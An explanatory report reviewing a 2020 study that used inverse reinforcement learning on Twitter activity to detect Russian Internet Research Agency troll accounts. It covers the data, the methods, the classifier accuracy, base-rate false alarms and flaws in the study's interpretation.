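# Detecting Russian Troll Accounts with Inverse Reinforcement Learning: The 2020 Study by Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara

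## Who were the Russian trolls, and why were they hard to detect?

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian company whose staff ran false social media accounts, many of them posing as Americans around the 2016 US presidential election. *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara, 2020) proposed a way to identify such accounts on Twitter using only what each account did and how other accounts had just responded to it, not what it wrote. The researchers estimated from this behavior what each account seemed to find rewarding, then used the estimates to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new cases.

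Luca Luceri was then affiliated with the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland and the University of Bern. Silvia Giordano worked at the same Swiss university of applied sciences, and Emilio Ferrara worked at the Information Sciences Institute.

In this report, a troll is an account that a person runs for a state-backed influence operation, and a bot is an account that software controls. An ordinary user is any account in the data that is not on the list of trolls.

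### The IRA on Twitter

*Leaders or Followers?* (Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues, 2022) says the IRA began shortly after Vladimir Putin's election in 2012. Its first workers wrote favorable posts on Russian blogs and websites. The company was officially registered to the billionaire Yevgeny Prigozhin in 2013. That year the undercover reporter Alexandra Garmazhapova published an exposé in Russia, and in 2015 The New York Times described the "troll factory" to American readers.

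In February 2018 Special Counsel Robert Mueller indicted 13 Russians and three Russian organizations over the campaign in the United States. *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online*, by House Intelligence Committee Democrats, quotes his charges at length. Mueller alleged that IRA staff posed as Americans, sometimes using real people's stolen identities, to run pages and groups on divisive issues, buy political advertisements and stage rallies in the country. According to the charges, their strategic goal was to sow discord, and by early to mid-2016 they were also supporting Donald Trump and disparaging Hillary Clinton.

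Twitter (2018) tied 3,841 accounts to the IRA. It counted 175,993 tweets from them in the period it investigated around the election, and only about 8.4% of those concerned the election. Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (2018) found in *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* that conservative trolls wrote about refugees, terrorism and Islam, while liberal trolls wrote more about school shootings and the police. A detector that looked for one topic or one political opinion would therefore have missed much of the operation.

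In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds and found no evidence of a meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

Bots were easier to detect than trolls because software tends to leave traces of automation. Twitter says it looks for signs such as near-instantaneous replies, non-random timing of tweets and coordinated engagement. It reported 50,258 automated, Russian-linked accounts that tweeted about the election, which it counted separately from the IRA's. Outside researchers also had tools such as Botometer, which scores an account on more than a thousand features of its language, contacts and timing. People run troll accounts, so signs of automation are of little help in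 finding them. Luceri and colleagues also cite a finding by Zannettou and colleagues that state-sponsored trolls change their behavior over time, so a profile drawn from one period may not fit the next.

Luceri and colleagues assume that humans ran every account on their list. This is reasonable, but Twitter had only linked each account to the IRA and had not established how the IRA operated it.

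### Where the labels came from

Training and testing a classifier requires examples whose correct labels are already known. Luceri and colleagues took theirs from a list of 2,752 Russian troll accounts on Twitter. Twitter identified the accounts, and the Democratic minority on the House Intelligence Committee introduced them into the record at a hearing in November 2017, though Luceri and colleagues, like most researchers, credit the list to the US Congress.

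At least one account on the list belonged to an ordinary person. Motherboard (2017) found that one handle was that of Robert Delaware, a Californian who had moved to the country of Georgia in 2010 and tweeted mostly about books, films and television. The reporters checked his identity against his Facebook account and emails Twitter had sent to the handle's owner. Delaware could only guess why his account was listed. He had tweeted for years from a country that borders Russia, and in 2014 he had used the hashtag of a hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant. A journalist later connected the hoax to the IRA. Delaware says he suspected a hoax at the time and was asking the Department of Homeland Security to investigate. Twitter restored his account within days of the story, according to Motherboard's follow-up, *Twitter Re-Activated an Account*, but would not say whether it had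 misidentified others.

Twitter later came to think it had misidentified some accounts. By the time the House Intelligence Committee Democrats published an updated list in 2018, Twitter had withdrawn 14 of the original handles, partly because some might be real people's accounts that someone else had taken over. It had also found 1,103 more, bringing the total to 3,841. In February 2019, Twitter made a larger correction, reassigning 228 accounts from the IRA to a separate operation in Venezuela. This correction probably matters little for a study of 2016, since most of those accounts came online in mid-2017, as Bloomberg News reported in *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019).

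The 14 withdrawn handles make up about half a percent of the list, too few to distort a study like this much. It is harder to say how many trolls may have been mislabeled as ordinary users. The 1,103 later additions were missing from the list Luceri and colleagues used, so any of them that tweeted about the election could have entered the data that way.

### From a million accounts to 2,323

Twitter had suspended the trolls, and their tweets were no longer public. Badawy and colleagues, a group that included Ferrara, recovered many of the tweets through Crimson Hexagon, a commercial analytics platform that sold access to Twitter data, including tweets since deleted. They found 1,148 of the listed accounts, about 42%. Luceri and colleagues, who reused the collection, reported that the trolls had posted over 1.2 million tweets.

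To find ordinary users, Badawy and colleagues searched for 23 hashtags and keywords about the election, among them #trump2016, #neverhillary, #imwithher and #nevertrump, with further terms for the debates and the third-party candidates. They then added tweets by the same people that contained none of these terms, which showed how those people behaved when they were not discussing the election. Luceri and colleagues count 12,361,285 tweets from 1,166,760 ordinary users. Ordinary users had to have tweeted about the election at least once to be included, while accounts on the list counted as trolls whatever they wrote about.

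Most of these accounts had too little recorded activity to study. Luceri and colleagues kept an account only if it had at least 10 active events (its own posts, including retweets and replies) and at least 10 passive ones, in which someone else retweeted, replied to or mentioned it. This left 342 trolls and 1,981 ordinary users, each with a chronological sequence of at least 20 events.

About 30% of the trolls passed this filter, compared with roughly one in 590 ordinary users, because the average troll in the collection had posted over a thousand tweets and the average ordinary user fewer than eleven. The comparison is therefore between trolls and unusually active people whom others notice. This is arguably the fairer test, because a classifier cannot succeed just by flagging whoever posts a lot. But the filter also limits the results to active accounts with an audience, and it raises the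 trolls' share from about 0.1% of the accounts collected to 14.7% of the filtered data.

Some of the ordinary users were probably bots, and a filter based on activity would not remove them. Badawy and colleagues ran Botometer on users who had engaged with the trolls and estimated that about 5% of the liberals and 11% of the conservatives were bots.

### A first attempt with actions alone

Luceri and colleagues began with a method from *Unsupervised Clickstream Clustering For User Behavior Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) that groups people by their clickstreams, the sequences of actions they take on a site. The method represents each user as a point in a network and links users with similar sequences more strongly. It then divides the network into clusters and identifies the actions that distinguish each one. It uses no labels marking which users are suspect. The hope is that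 unusual accounts will end up together.

Luceri and colleagues gave the system every account's sequence of tweets, retweets, replies and mentions, and got five clusters.

| Cluster | Accounts | How its members differ from the other accounts | Share of trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 504 | Reply and retweet less | 17.0% |
| C2 | 162 | Tweet more, retweet less | 15.4% |
| C3 | 261 | Mention others more | 13.8% |
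| C4 | 1,034 | Retweet more | 17.1% |
| C5 | 362 | Reply more | 5% |

The trolls were spread across clusters. In four of them, the proportion of trolls was within about 2.5 percentage points of the 14.7% in the whole dataset, so knowing that an account belongs to one of these four barely helps to tell whether it is a troll. Luceri and colleagues concluded that this method could not distinguish trolls from other users.

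That is slightly too strong, because of C5. At the overall rate, about 53 of the frequent repliers would have been trolls, but only about 18 were, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Trolls of this kind seem to have been less likely than other busy accounts to reply constantly. This is still of little practical use, since it only marks a minority of accounts as less likely to be trolls.

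Luceri and colleagues drew a broader lesson from the failure, which was that a clickstream records what an account does but not how other people interact with it. Two accounts may tweet equally often even if only one of them tweets more after being retweeted. If trolls work to a plan and ordinary users tweet partly for approval, they should respond differently to feedback, even where their totals look the same. According to *Engaging with others*, a separate analysis of the IRA's English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, engagement with accounts outside the network was central to the operation and key to introducing new trolls.

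However, the clustering result does not prove that feedback is necessary. The system grouped accounts by their largest differences without using labels, and those differences may not be the ones that separate trolls from other users. A classifier trained on the labels might have found a useful pattern in the same actions.

### Classifiers, rewards and the inverse problem

A classifier of this sort is trained on accounts whose labels are known, each described by a set of numbers. It learns which combinations of numbers go with each label, then scores new accounts by how troll-like they are. The usual measure of success here is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen troll a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary user. Luceri and colleagues reached an AUC of 89.1%, where guessing yields 50% and perfect ranking 100%.

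The AUC compares one troll with one ordinary user, so it does not depend on how rare trolls are, but the number of false alarms per troll does. In the unfiltered collection, wrongly flagging just 1% of ordinary users would produce about 11,700 false alarms, ten times the number of trolls.

Luceri and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to produce the numbers they gave their classifier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot in a maze, takes an action that leads to a new situation and a reward or penalty. Over many rounds, the agent learns which actions earn rewards. The designer supplies the rewards, and the training produces the behavior.

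In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher starts with behavior and works back to rewards that would explain it. Someone who watched a robot turn left at every junction on its way to a charging point might infer that it has learned to seek charging. In the Twitter study, each account is treated like the robot, and other users are its surroundings. The researchers use IRL to estimate the account's rewards from what it does after other users retweet it, reply to or mention it, or don't respond.

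One origin of inverse reinforcement learning is Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which formalized the problem and gave three algorithms for it. Ng and Russell also identified the central difficulty, which is that many different sets of rewards can explain the same behavior equally well. For example, if every action earned a reward of zero, any behavior would be optimal. They chose rewards that separate the observed behavior as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Later methods must also choose among the possible rewards, but do so in other ways. Because the resulting rewards are one of several explanations that would fit the behavior, some caution is needed before treating them as an account's motives.

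Das and Lavoie (2014), in *The Effects of Feedback on Human Behavior in Social Media*, had already applied the idea to social media for a different purpose. They studied 1,696 users of Reddit, a site divided into thousands of communities, to learn why people post in one community rather than another. In their model, each user starts with preferences among the communities. A post that earns a reward makes the user more likely to return to that community, and the effect of older rewards fades. The reward is a weighted sum of the votes a post received, the replies it drew and a fixed amount that depends on the type of post. Das and Lavoie estimated the weights from 174,783 posts and comments.

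Votes counted for more than replies, perhaps because a reply can be hostile. The fixed amount was surprisingly large, which means that people tended to return to where they had posted before, whatever the response. Das and Lavoie could not determine whether posting changed people's habits or reflected a change that had already happened. The model as a whole did well on a good test, predicting which community a user would choose next in held-back data better than every simpler method they tried.

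Das and Lavoie estimated a single reward function for all their users, which suits studying what people in general respond to. To tell trolls from ordinary users, Luceri and colleagues needed a separate set of rewards for each account, so that the rewards could differ between the two groups. As far as they knew, nobody had used IRL to classify accounts before.

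## How does the method infer incentives from an account's activity?

Luceri and colleagues describe each account's activity as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes one choice after another without knowing for certain what each will lead to. The model has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions it can take;
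- transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- rewards, here one number for each pair of a state and an action;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward one step ahead is worth 90% of an immediate one. At 0, only immediate rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state.

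### Twitter as a Markov decision process

In the Twitter version, the state is the feedback the account has just received: a retweet (RT), a reply or mention (RP), or nothing (NT). The account then has four actions: post an original tweet (tw), retweet someone else (rt), reply to or mention someone (rp), or do nothing (nt). Capital letters stand for what other people do and lowercase letters for what the account does. Three states and four actions make twelve state-action pairs. For example, (RT,tw) means that someone retweeted the account and it then posted an original tweet.

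Luceri and colleagues put every tweet that involves an account in chronological order and treat each one as a step in the model. The steps do not measure the time between tweets, so a silence of five minutes looks the same as one of five months. The states also leave out what anyone wrote, how many people responded and who they were, so a retweet from a fellow troll counts the same as one from a stranger.

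One of the twelve pairs, (NT,nt), never appears in the data. It would mean that nobody engaged with the account and the account did nothing, which leaves no tweet to collect. The data therefore capture inaction only when the account ignores a retweet, a reply or a mention.

### From a timeline to a trajectory

Suppose an account posts a tweet about a debate when nobody has recently responded to it. Someone retweets the post, and the account does nothing. Someone else replies, and the account answers. Later, with no new feedback, it tweets again. Its trajectory, the list of its state-action pairs in order of time, is:

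(NT,tw), (RT,nt), (RP,rp), (NT,tw)

Luceri and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities by counting triplets of a state, an action and the next state. This trajectory contains three: (NT,tw,RT), (RT,nt,RP) and (RP,rp,NT). Each pair has only one known successor so far, so counting gives every one of these transitions a probability of 100%, which is obviously too confident. Suppose the record then continues for six more steps:

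(RT,tw), (NT,tw), (NT,rt), (NT,tw), (RT,nt), (RP,nt)

The account has now tweeted four times in state NT. Three of those tweets were followed by a retweet, and the other got no feedback. The estimated chance that a tweet in this state leads to a retweet is therefore 75%. The estimated chance of no feedback is 25%, and the estimated chance of a reply is zero because none has happened yet.

The same kind of counting estimates the policy. The account was in state NT five times, tweeted on four of them and retweeted on one, so its estimated policy in that state is 80% tw and 20% rt. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that such estimates approach the true probabilities if every state and every pair keeps recurring. Many Twitter records are too short for that. An account with the minimum of 20 events yields at most 19 transitions, but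 there are 33 possible triplets (eleven observable pairs, each with three possible next states). Luceri and colleagues do not explain how they handled pairs that an account never showed.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The main method in the study comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to learn which roads and turns taxi drivers prefer. They had over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. Real drivers take detours and make mistakes, so a model in which everyone always takes the best route would fail on the first odd trip. Ziebart and colleagues instead gave every possible route some probability. In the simplest case, where each action has a certain result, the formula is:

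probability of a trajectory = exp(total reward) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Less rewarding behavior is therefore unlikely but never impossible. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this important for modeling people, because a poor choice can then count as a random mistake.

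The approach worked well on the taxi data. On trips that Ziebart and colleagues had held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

The method describes each state-action pair by a few features and gives each feature a weight. The reward for a pair is the sum of the weights of the features it has, so the method does not estimate each reward separately. Luceri and colleagues use five yes-or-no features: RT, RP, tw, rt and rp. In that order, (RT,tw) becomes (1,0,1,0,0) and (NT,rp) becomes (0,0,0,0,1). The state NT and the action nt, in which nothing happens, have no features of their own, so (NT,nt) is all zeros.

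To find the weights, the method goes through a loop:

1. Start with arbitrary weights and calculate the twelve rewards.
2. Work out the policy that these rewards would produce, given the account's transition probabilities.
3. Calculate how often, on average, an account with that policy would show each feature over a record of the same length.
4. Compare these expected counts with the real ones. Raise the weight of any feature that the account shows more often than expected, and lower the weight of any that it shows less often.
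5. Repeat until the expected and observed counts match.

The invented account tweeted in five of its ten steps. The method raises the tw weight if the model predicts three tweets under the current weights, and lowers it if the model predicts seven.

Many probability distributions over trajectories would match the same counts. The exponential formula gives the one with the most entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching the counts. The model therefore adds no preferences that the counts don't support.

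The 2008 method is less suited to settings where the results of actions are uncertain. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behavior, which keeps the calculation manageable. This is reasonable for roads, where a left turn reliably leads to the street on the left, but on Twitter other people decide whether a tweet gets a retweet. Gleave and Toyer show that in such settings the 2008 formula can make risky choices look too likely, because a high enough reward for a lucky outcome outweighs its low probability. They recommend a later version, maximum causal entropy, which bases each choice only on what the agent could know at the time.

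How much this bias toward risk affected the Twitter study depends on the software. Luceri and colleagues used code from Alger's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The published code scores each action by the average of what might follow, so the bias is probably small. The code is closer to a rival method in the taxi study, which chooses action by action, than to Ziebart and colleagues' own formula. The rival method did nearly as well in that study, matching 77.3% of the distance.

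Alger's code returns one reward per state, so Luceri and colleagues must have adapted it to produce one per state-action pair, but they do not explain how. The code also starts from random weights and lets the user choose the discount factor and the number of rounds, neither of which they report in their account of the method. If they ran too few rounds, the results would still partly reflect the random starting weights. The results might also partly reflect how active each account was, because the code adds up features over the whole record and so makes larger adjustments for longer records.

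Luceri and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of their 2,323 accounts, using only that account's trajectory, whereas Ziebart and colleagues learned a single set of weights from roughly 1,850 taxi trips. Each of the account models produced twelve rewards, one for each state-action pair, which served as the classifier's input for that account. Luceri and colleagues read a high reward as a sign that the account is strongly motivated to take that action in that state.

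### The deep variant

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features as input and returns a reward. The loop is otherwise much the same. The method compares how often the agent was in each situation with how often the model predicts it would be there, then passes the difference back through the network to adjust its weights. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the 2008 method is a special case of theirs, in which the network has one output connected directly to the features.

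A network can learn rewards that depend on combinations of features. In simple simulated tasks, the deep version matched the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and beat them on a new one whose true rewards depended on complicated combinations of features. However, a more flexible model can probably also fit chance patterns in a short record more easily. Luceri and colleagues tried both versions and based most of their analysis on the linear one, which usually led to better classification.

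### What the linear equation implies

The linear version has a consequence that Luceri and colleagues do not discuss. This report derives it from their equation and list of features.

Each pair has at most one state feature and one action feature. Its reward is therefore a state weight plus an action weight, where the weights for NT and nt are zero. Suppose an account has these weights: RT 0.5, RP 0.2, tw 0.9, rt 0.4 and rp 0.1. Its twelve rewards are:

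| State | tw | rt | rp | nt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RP | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| NT | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Only five of these numbers can vary independently. The rewards for (NT,tw), (NT,rt), (NT,rp), (RT,nt) and (RP,nt) are the five weights themselves. The reward for (NT,nt) is zero for every account, and the remaining rewards are sums of the weights. These sums add no information, although they may help a classifier that uses one number at a time.

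The gap between tweeting and silence is 0.9 in every row. The state weight raises or lowers the whole row, so it cancels out when the account compares two actions in the same state. In this model, an account's immediate preference for tweeting over silence is therefore the same whether or not anyone has just retweeted it. This is awkward because Luceri and colleagues used IRL to capture how accounts respond to feedback.

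The model can still predict more tweeting in one state than in another, but only because of the rewards that might follow later. If tweets that follow a retweet tend to bring further retweets, and the RT weight is high, the model will predict more tweeting in state RT. If only immediate rewards counted, it would predict the same policy in all three states. The discount factor therefore strongly affects how well the linear version can reflect responses to feedback, and it is one of the settings the study leaves out.

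The deep variant does not have this restriction. Each of the twelve pairs has a different combination of ones and zeros, so a large enough network can assign any reward to each pair. For example, it could assign tweeting a higher reward than silence only after a retweet.

### Why behavior does not fix the rewards

Ng and Russell pointed out that even a perfect record of an agent's behavior would leave its rewards uncertain. For example, under the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice, a constant reward fits any behavior.

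The entropy principle removes this particular problem. Under the exponential formula, constant rewards predict that the account chooses at random, so they no longer fit an account that mostly tweets. Each set of rewards now leads to exactly one policy, but many sets of rewards still lead to the same policy, as *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

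Cao and colleagues worked out how much the rewards can vary without changing the policy. With three states and four actions, there are twelve rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to 100%, so a known policy gives only three independent numbers per state, or nine in all. This leaves three numbers, one per state, that can take any value without changing the policy. In practice the rewards are even less determined, because the data contain no cases of silence in state NT.

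Suppose we start with any rewards that fit the invented account's policy, with a discount factor of 0.9. If we raise the reward for every action in state RT by one point, then lower the reward for every state-action pair by 0.9 times its chance of leading to RT, the predicted behavior stays the same. For example, a tweet in state NT has a 75% chance of leading to RT, so its reward falls by 0.675. The account now gets less from tweeting and more from the retweets that follow, and the two changes cancel out exactly.

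One set of rewards might describe someone who tweets for its own sake, and the other someone who tweets to get retweets. Luceri and colleagues hoped to find this kind of difference between trolls and ordinary users, but behavior alone cannot show which set of rewards applies. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to much more general settings, so better algorithms will not remove it.

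The linear equation rules out most such trade-offs, because the adjusted rewards would usually no longer be sums of a state weight and an action weight. But this additive form is an assumption, and nothing in the data shows that people's rewards follow it.

More varied observations could help identify an account's rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it act under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided its rewards stay the same. Luceri and colleagues had only one record of each account, on one platform.

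The weights can help a classifier detect trolls even if they don't reflect an account's true motives, provided they are computed the same way for every account and tend to differ between trolls and ordinary users. An account that tweets constantly will tend to get a high tw weight whether its owner enjoys tweeting, wants attention or follows a manager's orders. If trolls tweet more than other users, that weight will help identify them, even though it can't be used to determine why they tweet.

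The rewards also depend on how other people respond to an account, because Luceri and colleagues calculate the transition probabilities from each account's own record. Two accounts with identical policies can therefore get different rewards if one has a more responsive audience. This may help the classifier, since trolls and ordinary users may well attract different responses, but it is another reason not to treat the rewards as a direct measure of motivation.

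Later researchers have described accounts by their policies, which avoids having to choose among equivalent rewards. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu, 2025) compared Reddit users by policies inferred with a deep version of the method. One of the classifiers for Reddit trolls in *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) used policies calculated from simple counts, like the 80% and 20% for the invented account, without using rewards.

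## How well did it separate trolls from ordinary users, and what did it say about them?

Luceri and colleagues, whose paper also circulated as *Don't Feed the Troll* (2020), used the twelve rewards for each account to test whether a classifier could recognize trolls it had not seen before. Their data had nearly six ordinary users for every troll, so labeling everyone an ordinary user would have been right 85% of the time without detecting any trolls.

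The researchers kept the numbers of trolls and ordinary users similar by undersampling, which means using only part of the larger class at a time. They split the 1,981 ordinary users into five parts of about 396 and repeated the evaluation with each part. Each evaluation used 10-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the accounts into ten groups with the same share of trolls, trained the classifier on nine groups and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. Each test group contained about 34 trolls and 40 ordinary users.

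### Accuracy

Luceri and colleagues tried eight standard classifiers, first with rewards from the linear version of the method and then with rewards from the deep version. These are the AUCs:

| Classifier | Linear rewards | Deep rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Random forest | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 84.4% | 79.8% |
| Gaussian process | 83.8% | 85.6% |
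| Nearest neighbors | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Decision tree | 82.7% | 74.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Support vector classifier | 74.2% | 85.4% |

The linear rewards did better with six of the eight classifiers, including AdaBoost, which had the best result overall. AdaBoost trains a series of weak classifiers, each often just a cutoff on a single number, and gives more weight at each step to the accounts that the earlier ones got wrong. The final score is a weighted vote of all the weak classifiers. Luceri and colleagues used 500 of them, a setting they chose by trying many combinations and keeping the best.

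The AUC of 89.1% is probably a little too high. It is the best of sixteen results, and Luceri and colleagues do not mention holding out accounts to test their final choice of classifier and settings. With only 342 trolls, chance could shift the AUC by roughly 2.5 points in either direction, so AdaBoost's lead over the random forest may be due to chance. But even the worst of the sixteen combinations reached 74%, well above guessing, so the rewards clearly help distinguish trolls from ordinary users.

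The deep version did worse, which is somewhat surprising. Only that version can represent an account as having a stronger immediate preference for tweeting after a retweet than after silence, so one might expect its rewards to work better if trolls stood out mainly by such preferences. It may have done worse because many of the records are short and a flexible model fits chance patterns in them, so the comparison doesn't show that these preferences are unimportant. But it does show that a classifier can do fairly well without them.

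The AUC measures how well a classifier ranks accounts, but anyone using the classifier must also choose a score above which to flag an account. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022), a later paper from the same group by Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, reports the same AUC for the method. It also reports that the method caught 85.0% of trolls, that 84.0% of the accounts it flagged were trolls, and that it labeled 83.0% of all accounts correctly.

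Accuracy improved as Luceri and colleagues raised the minimum number of active and passive events an account needed to be included. They attribute this to the method having more information about each account. That is plausible, but a higher minimum also changes which accounts are in the test, and very active trolls may be easier to recognize for other reasons. A cleaner experiment would have kept the same accounts and shortened their records. Ezzeddine and colleagues say that the 2020 study found lower accuracy with fewer than ten events of each kind, so they kept the same minimum.

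### How many of the flagged accounts would be trolls?

Those percentages apply to a test with similar numbers of trolls and ordinary users, like the one in the 2020 study. When ordinary users far outnumber trolls, they can make up most of the flagged accounts even if the method wrongly flags only a small share of them.

The following calculation is this report's own. It depends on the share of ordinary users that the model wrongly flags, which Ezzeddine and colleagues do not list. In a test with 342 trolls and 396 ordinary users, that share would be about 14% based on their figure for flagged accounts, or about 19% based on their figure for overall accuracy. The table assumes that the model wrongly flags 16% of ordinary users and catches 85% of trolls. It covers three mixtures of accounts: one round of the balanced test, all the accounts that passed the activity filter, and the whole collection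 before filtering.

| | Balanced test | Filtered data | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolls | 342 | 342 | 1,148 |
| Ordinary users | 396 | 1,981 | 1,166,760 |
| Trolls flagged | 291 | 291 | 976 |
| Ordinary users flagged | 63 | 317 | 186,682 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are trolls | 82% | 48% | 0.52% |

In the filtered data, about half of the accounts the model flagged would belong to ordinary users. Trolls would make up 51% of the flagged accounts if the model wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary users, and 44% if it wrongly flagged 19%. A flagged account would still be about three times as likely to be a troll as one picked at random, so a model like this could help an investigator decide which accounts to look at first, but it would not be a good basis for suspending accounts automatically.

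The last column applies these estimated rates far beyond the active accounts in the test. Most accounts in the whole collection had too little activity to pass the filter, and with so little data the method's error rates on them would probably be higher. A platform could avoid part of this problem by scoring only active accounts. But the filtered data also contain an unusually high share of trolls, because the researchers started from a list of known trolls and tried to find as many of them as possible. Among active Twitter accounts in general, the share of trolls was presumably far below 14.7%.

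A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more trolls. For half of the flagged accounts in the whole collection to be trolls, the model would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary user in 1,200 while still catching 85% of trolls. The false alarm rate assumed in the table is about one in six.

### What the rewards showed

Luceri and colleagues also used the rewards to describe how trolls behave. They compared trolls with ordinary users on each of the twelve rewards, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value of a reward, this test compares the shares of trolls and ordinary users below that value, then takes the largest gap. It can therefore detect a difference in spread even if the averages are the same.

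Nine of the rewards differed significantly, at p < 0.01. This means that a gap as large as the one observed would arise less than 1% of the time if the two groups had the same distribution. The exceptions were:

- (NT,nt), doing nothing when there has been no feedback;
- (NT,rt), retweeting when there has been no feedback;
- (RP,rt), retweeting after a reply or mention.

If the tests included all 2,323 accounts, a gap of about ten percentage points would have been enough for statistical significance. Two groups can differ by that much and still overlap heavily.

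The linear equation sets the reward for (NT,nt) to zero for every account, whatever the data contain. Luceri and colleagues noticed that this reward hardly varied, but they attributed that to the absence of such cases from the data.

On average, trolls had higher rewards than ordinary users for posting an original tweet in all three states. The groups differed most after a retweet.

The researchers then worked back from the rewards to the five feature weights. They may have needed this step because Alger's code returns rewards, not weights. All five weights differed significantly between trolls and ordinary users. Trolls had higher average weights for tweeting and retweeting, while ordinary users had a higher average weight for the state RT, in which someone has just retweeted them. Luceri and colleagues took this to suggest that trolls concentrate on spreading material and that ordinary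 users may care more about what others think of them.

AdaBoost relied most on rewards for the states RT and RP, in which the account has just received feedback. The reward for staying silent after a reply or mention, (RP,nt), ranked first, and the reward for answering, (RP,rp), ranked fourth. The three rewards that didn't differ significantly between trolls and ordinary users were all among the five least important.

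The model computes each reward by adding weights, and silence has no weight of its own. The reward for staying silent after a reply, (RP,nt), is therefore just the RP weight, which the model adds to every action after a reply, including answering it. An account with a high reward for (RP,nt) does not necessarily prefer silence to answering, so these rewards do not show that trolls stand out by how readily they ignore people who reply to them.

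The exact ranking is also hard to interpret. Only five of the twelve rewards can vary independently, so AdaBoost can often get nearly the same information from several of them, and which one it uses may be partly accidental. The ranking still suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the weights for receiving feedback. Those weights may partly reflect how other people treated the accounts, since the trolls' records contain far more feedback per action.

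Luceri and colleagues argue that trolls could escape detection by behaving like ordinary users, but that doing so would make them less effective at harming online discussion. They did not test this claim. If the classifier relies mainly on what happens around replies and retweets, a troll might evade it by handling replies differently while posting as much as before.

### Two results that should agree

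The retweet finding has another problem. Luceri and colleagues report a significant difference between trolls and ordinary users in the retweet weight but none in the reward for (NT,rt). In the linear equation, that reward is the retweet weight itself, so the two tests should have given the same result.

The researchers standardized each reward before displaying it, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This cannot explain the mismatch if they standardized both groups together, because the accounts would stay in the same order and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test depends only on that order. Standardizing the groups separately would have given both an average of zero, hiding the trolls' higher average rewards for tweeting.

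They may have used different sets of ordinary users in the two tests. They may also have calculated the weights from rewards that no longer fitted the equation exactly, for example because they had already standardized the rewards. Solving twelve equations for five weights would then give only an approximate solution, and the retweet weight would no longer equal the reward for (NT,rt). Luceri (2020) repeats both results in his doctoral thesis, *Privacy Leakage and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Online Social Networks*, but neither the thesis nor the paper resolves the conflict.

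The claim that trolls are more motivated to retweet is doubtful for now. The claim about tweeting is better supported, because both the tweet weight and the matching reward, (NT,tw), differed significantly between trolls and ordinary users.

### Do trolls ignore feedback?

The study concludes that trolls act "regardless of the feedback they get from non-trolls" and focus on spreading their own content. The claim about non-trolls goes beyond the data, because the model does not record who gave the feedback.

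The main evidence offered that trolls ignore feedback is that they had higher average rewards for tweeting than ordinary users in every state. Testing that claim would require comparing the same accounts in different states. Suppose that trolls tweet 60% of the time after a retweet and 30% after no feedback, while ordinary users tweet 20% of the time in both cases. Trolls would then tweet more in both states, even though they respond to feedback and ordinary users don't.

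The standardized rewards also can't show how strongly either group's rewards depend on the state. Standardizing sets the average of each reward to zero, which removes any overall difference between the reward for tweeting after a retweet and the reward for tweeting after silence. The chart can still show which group has the higher reward for a given state-action pair.

Much of what Luceri and colleagues conclude is built into their linear model. A higher tweet weight for trolls raises their rewards for tweeting by the same amount in all three states, and only a difference in the state weights can offset it. The three higher rewards are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence.

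The model keeps every account's immediate preference for tweeting over silence the same in all three states, so in this limited sense ordinary users also tweet regardless of feedback. To show that trolls respond less to feedback, Luceri and colleagues would have had to compare the predicted policies, which also reflect later rewards, or count directly how often each account tweeted after a retweet, a reply or no feedback. They do not report the predicted policies.

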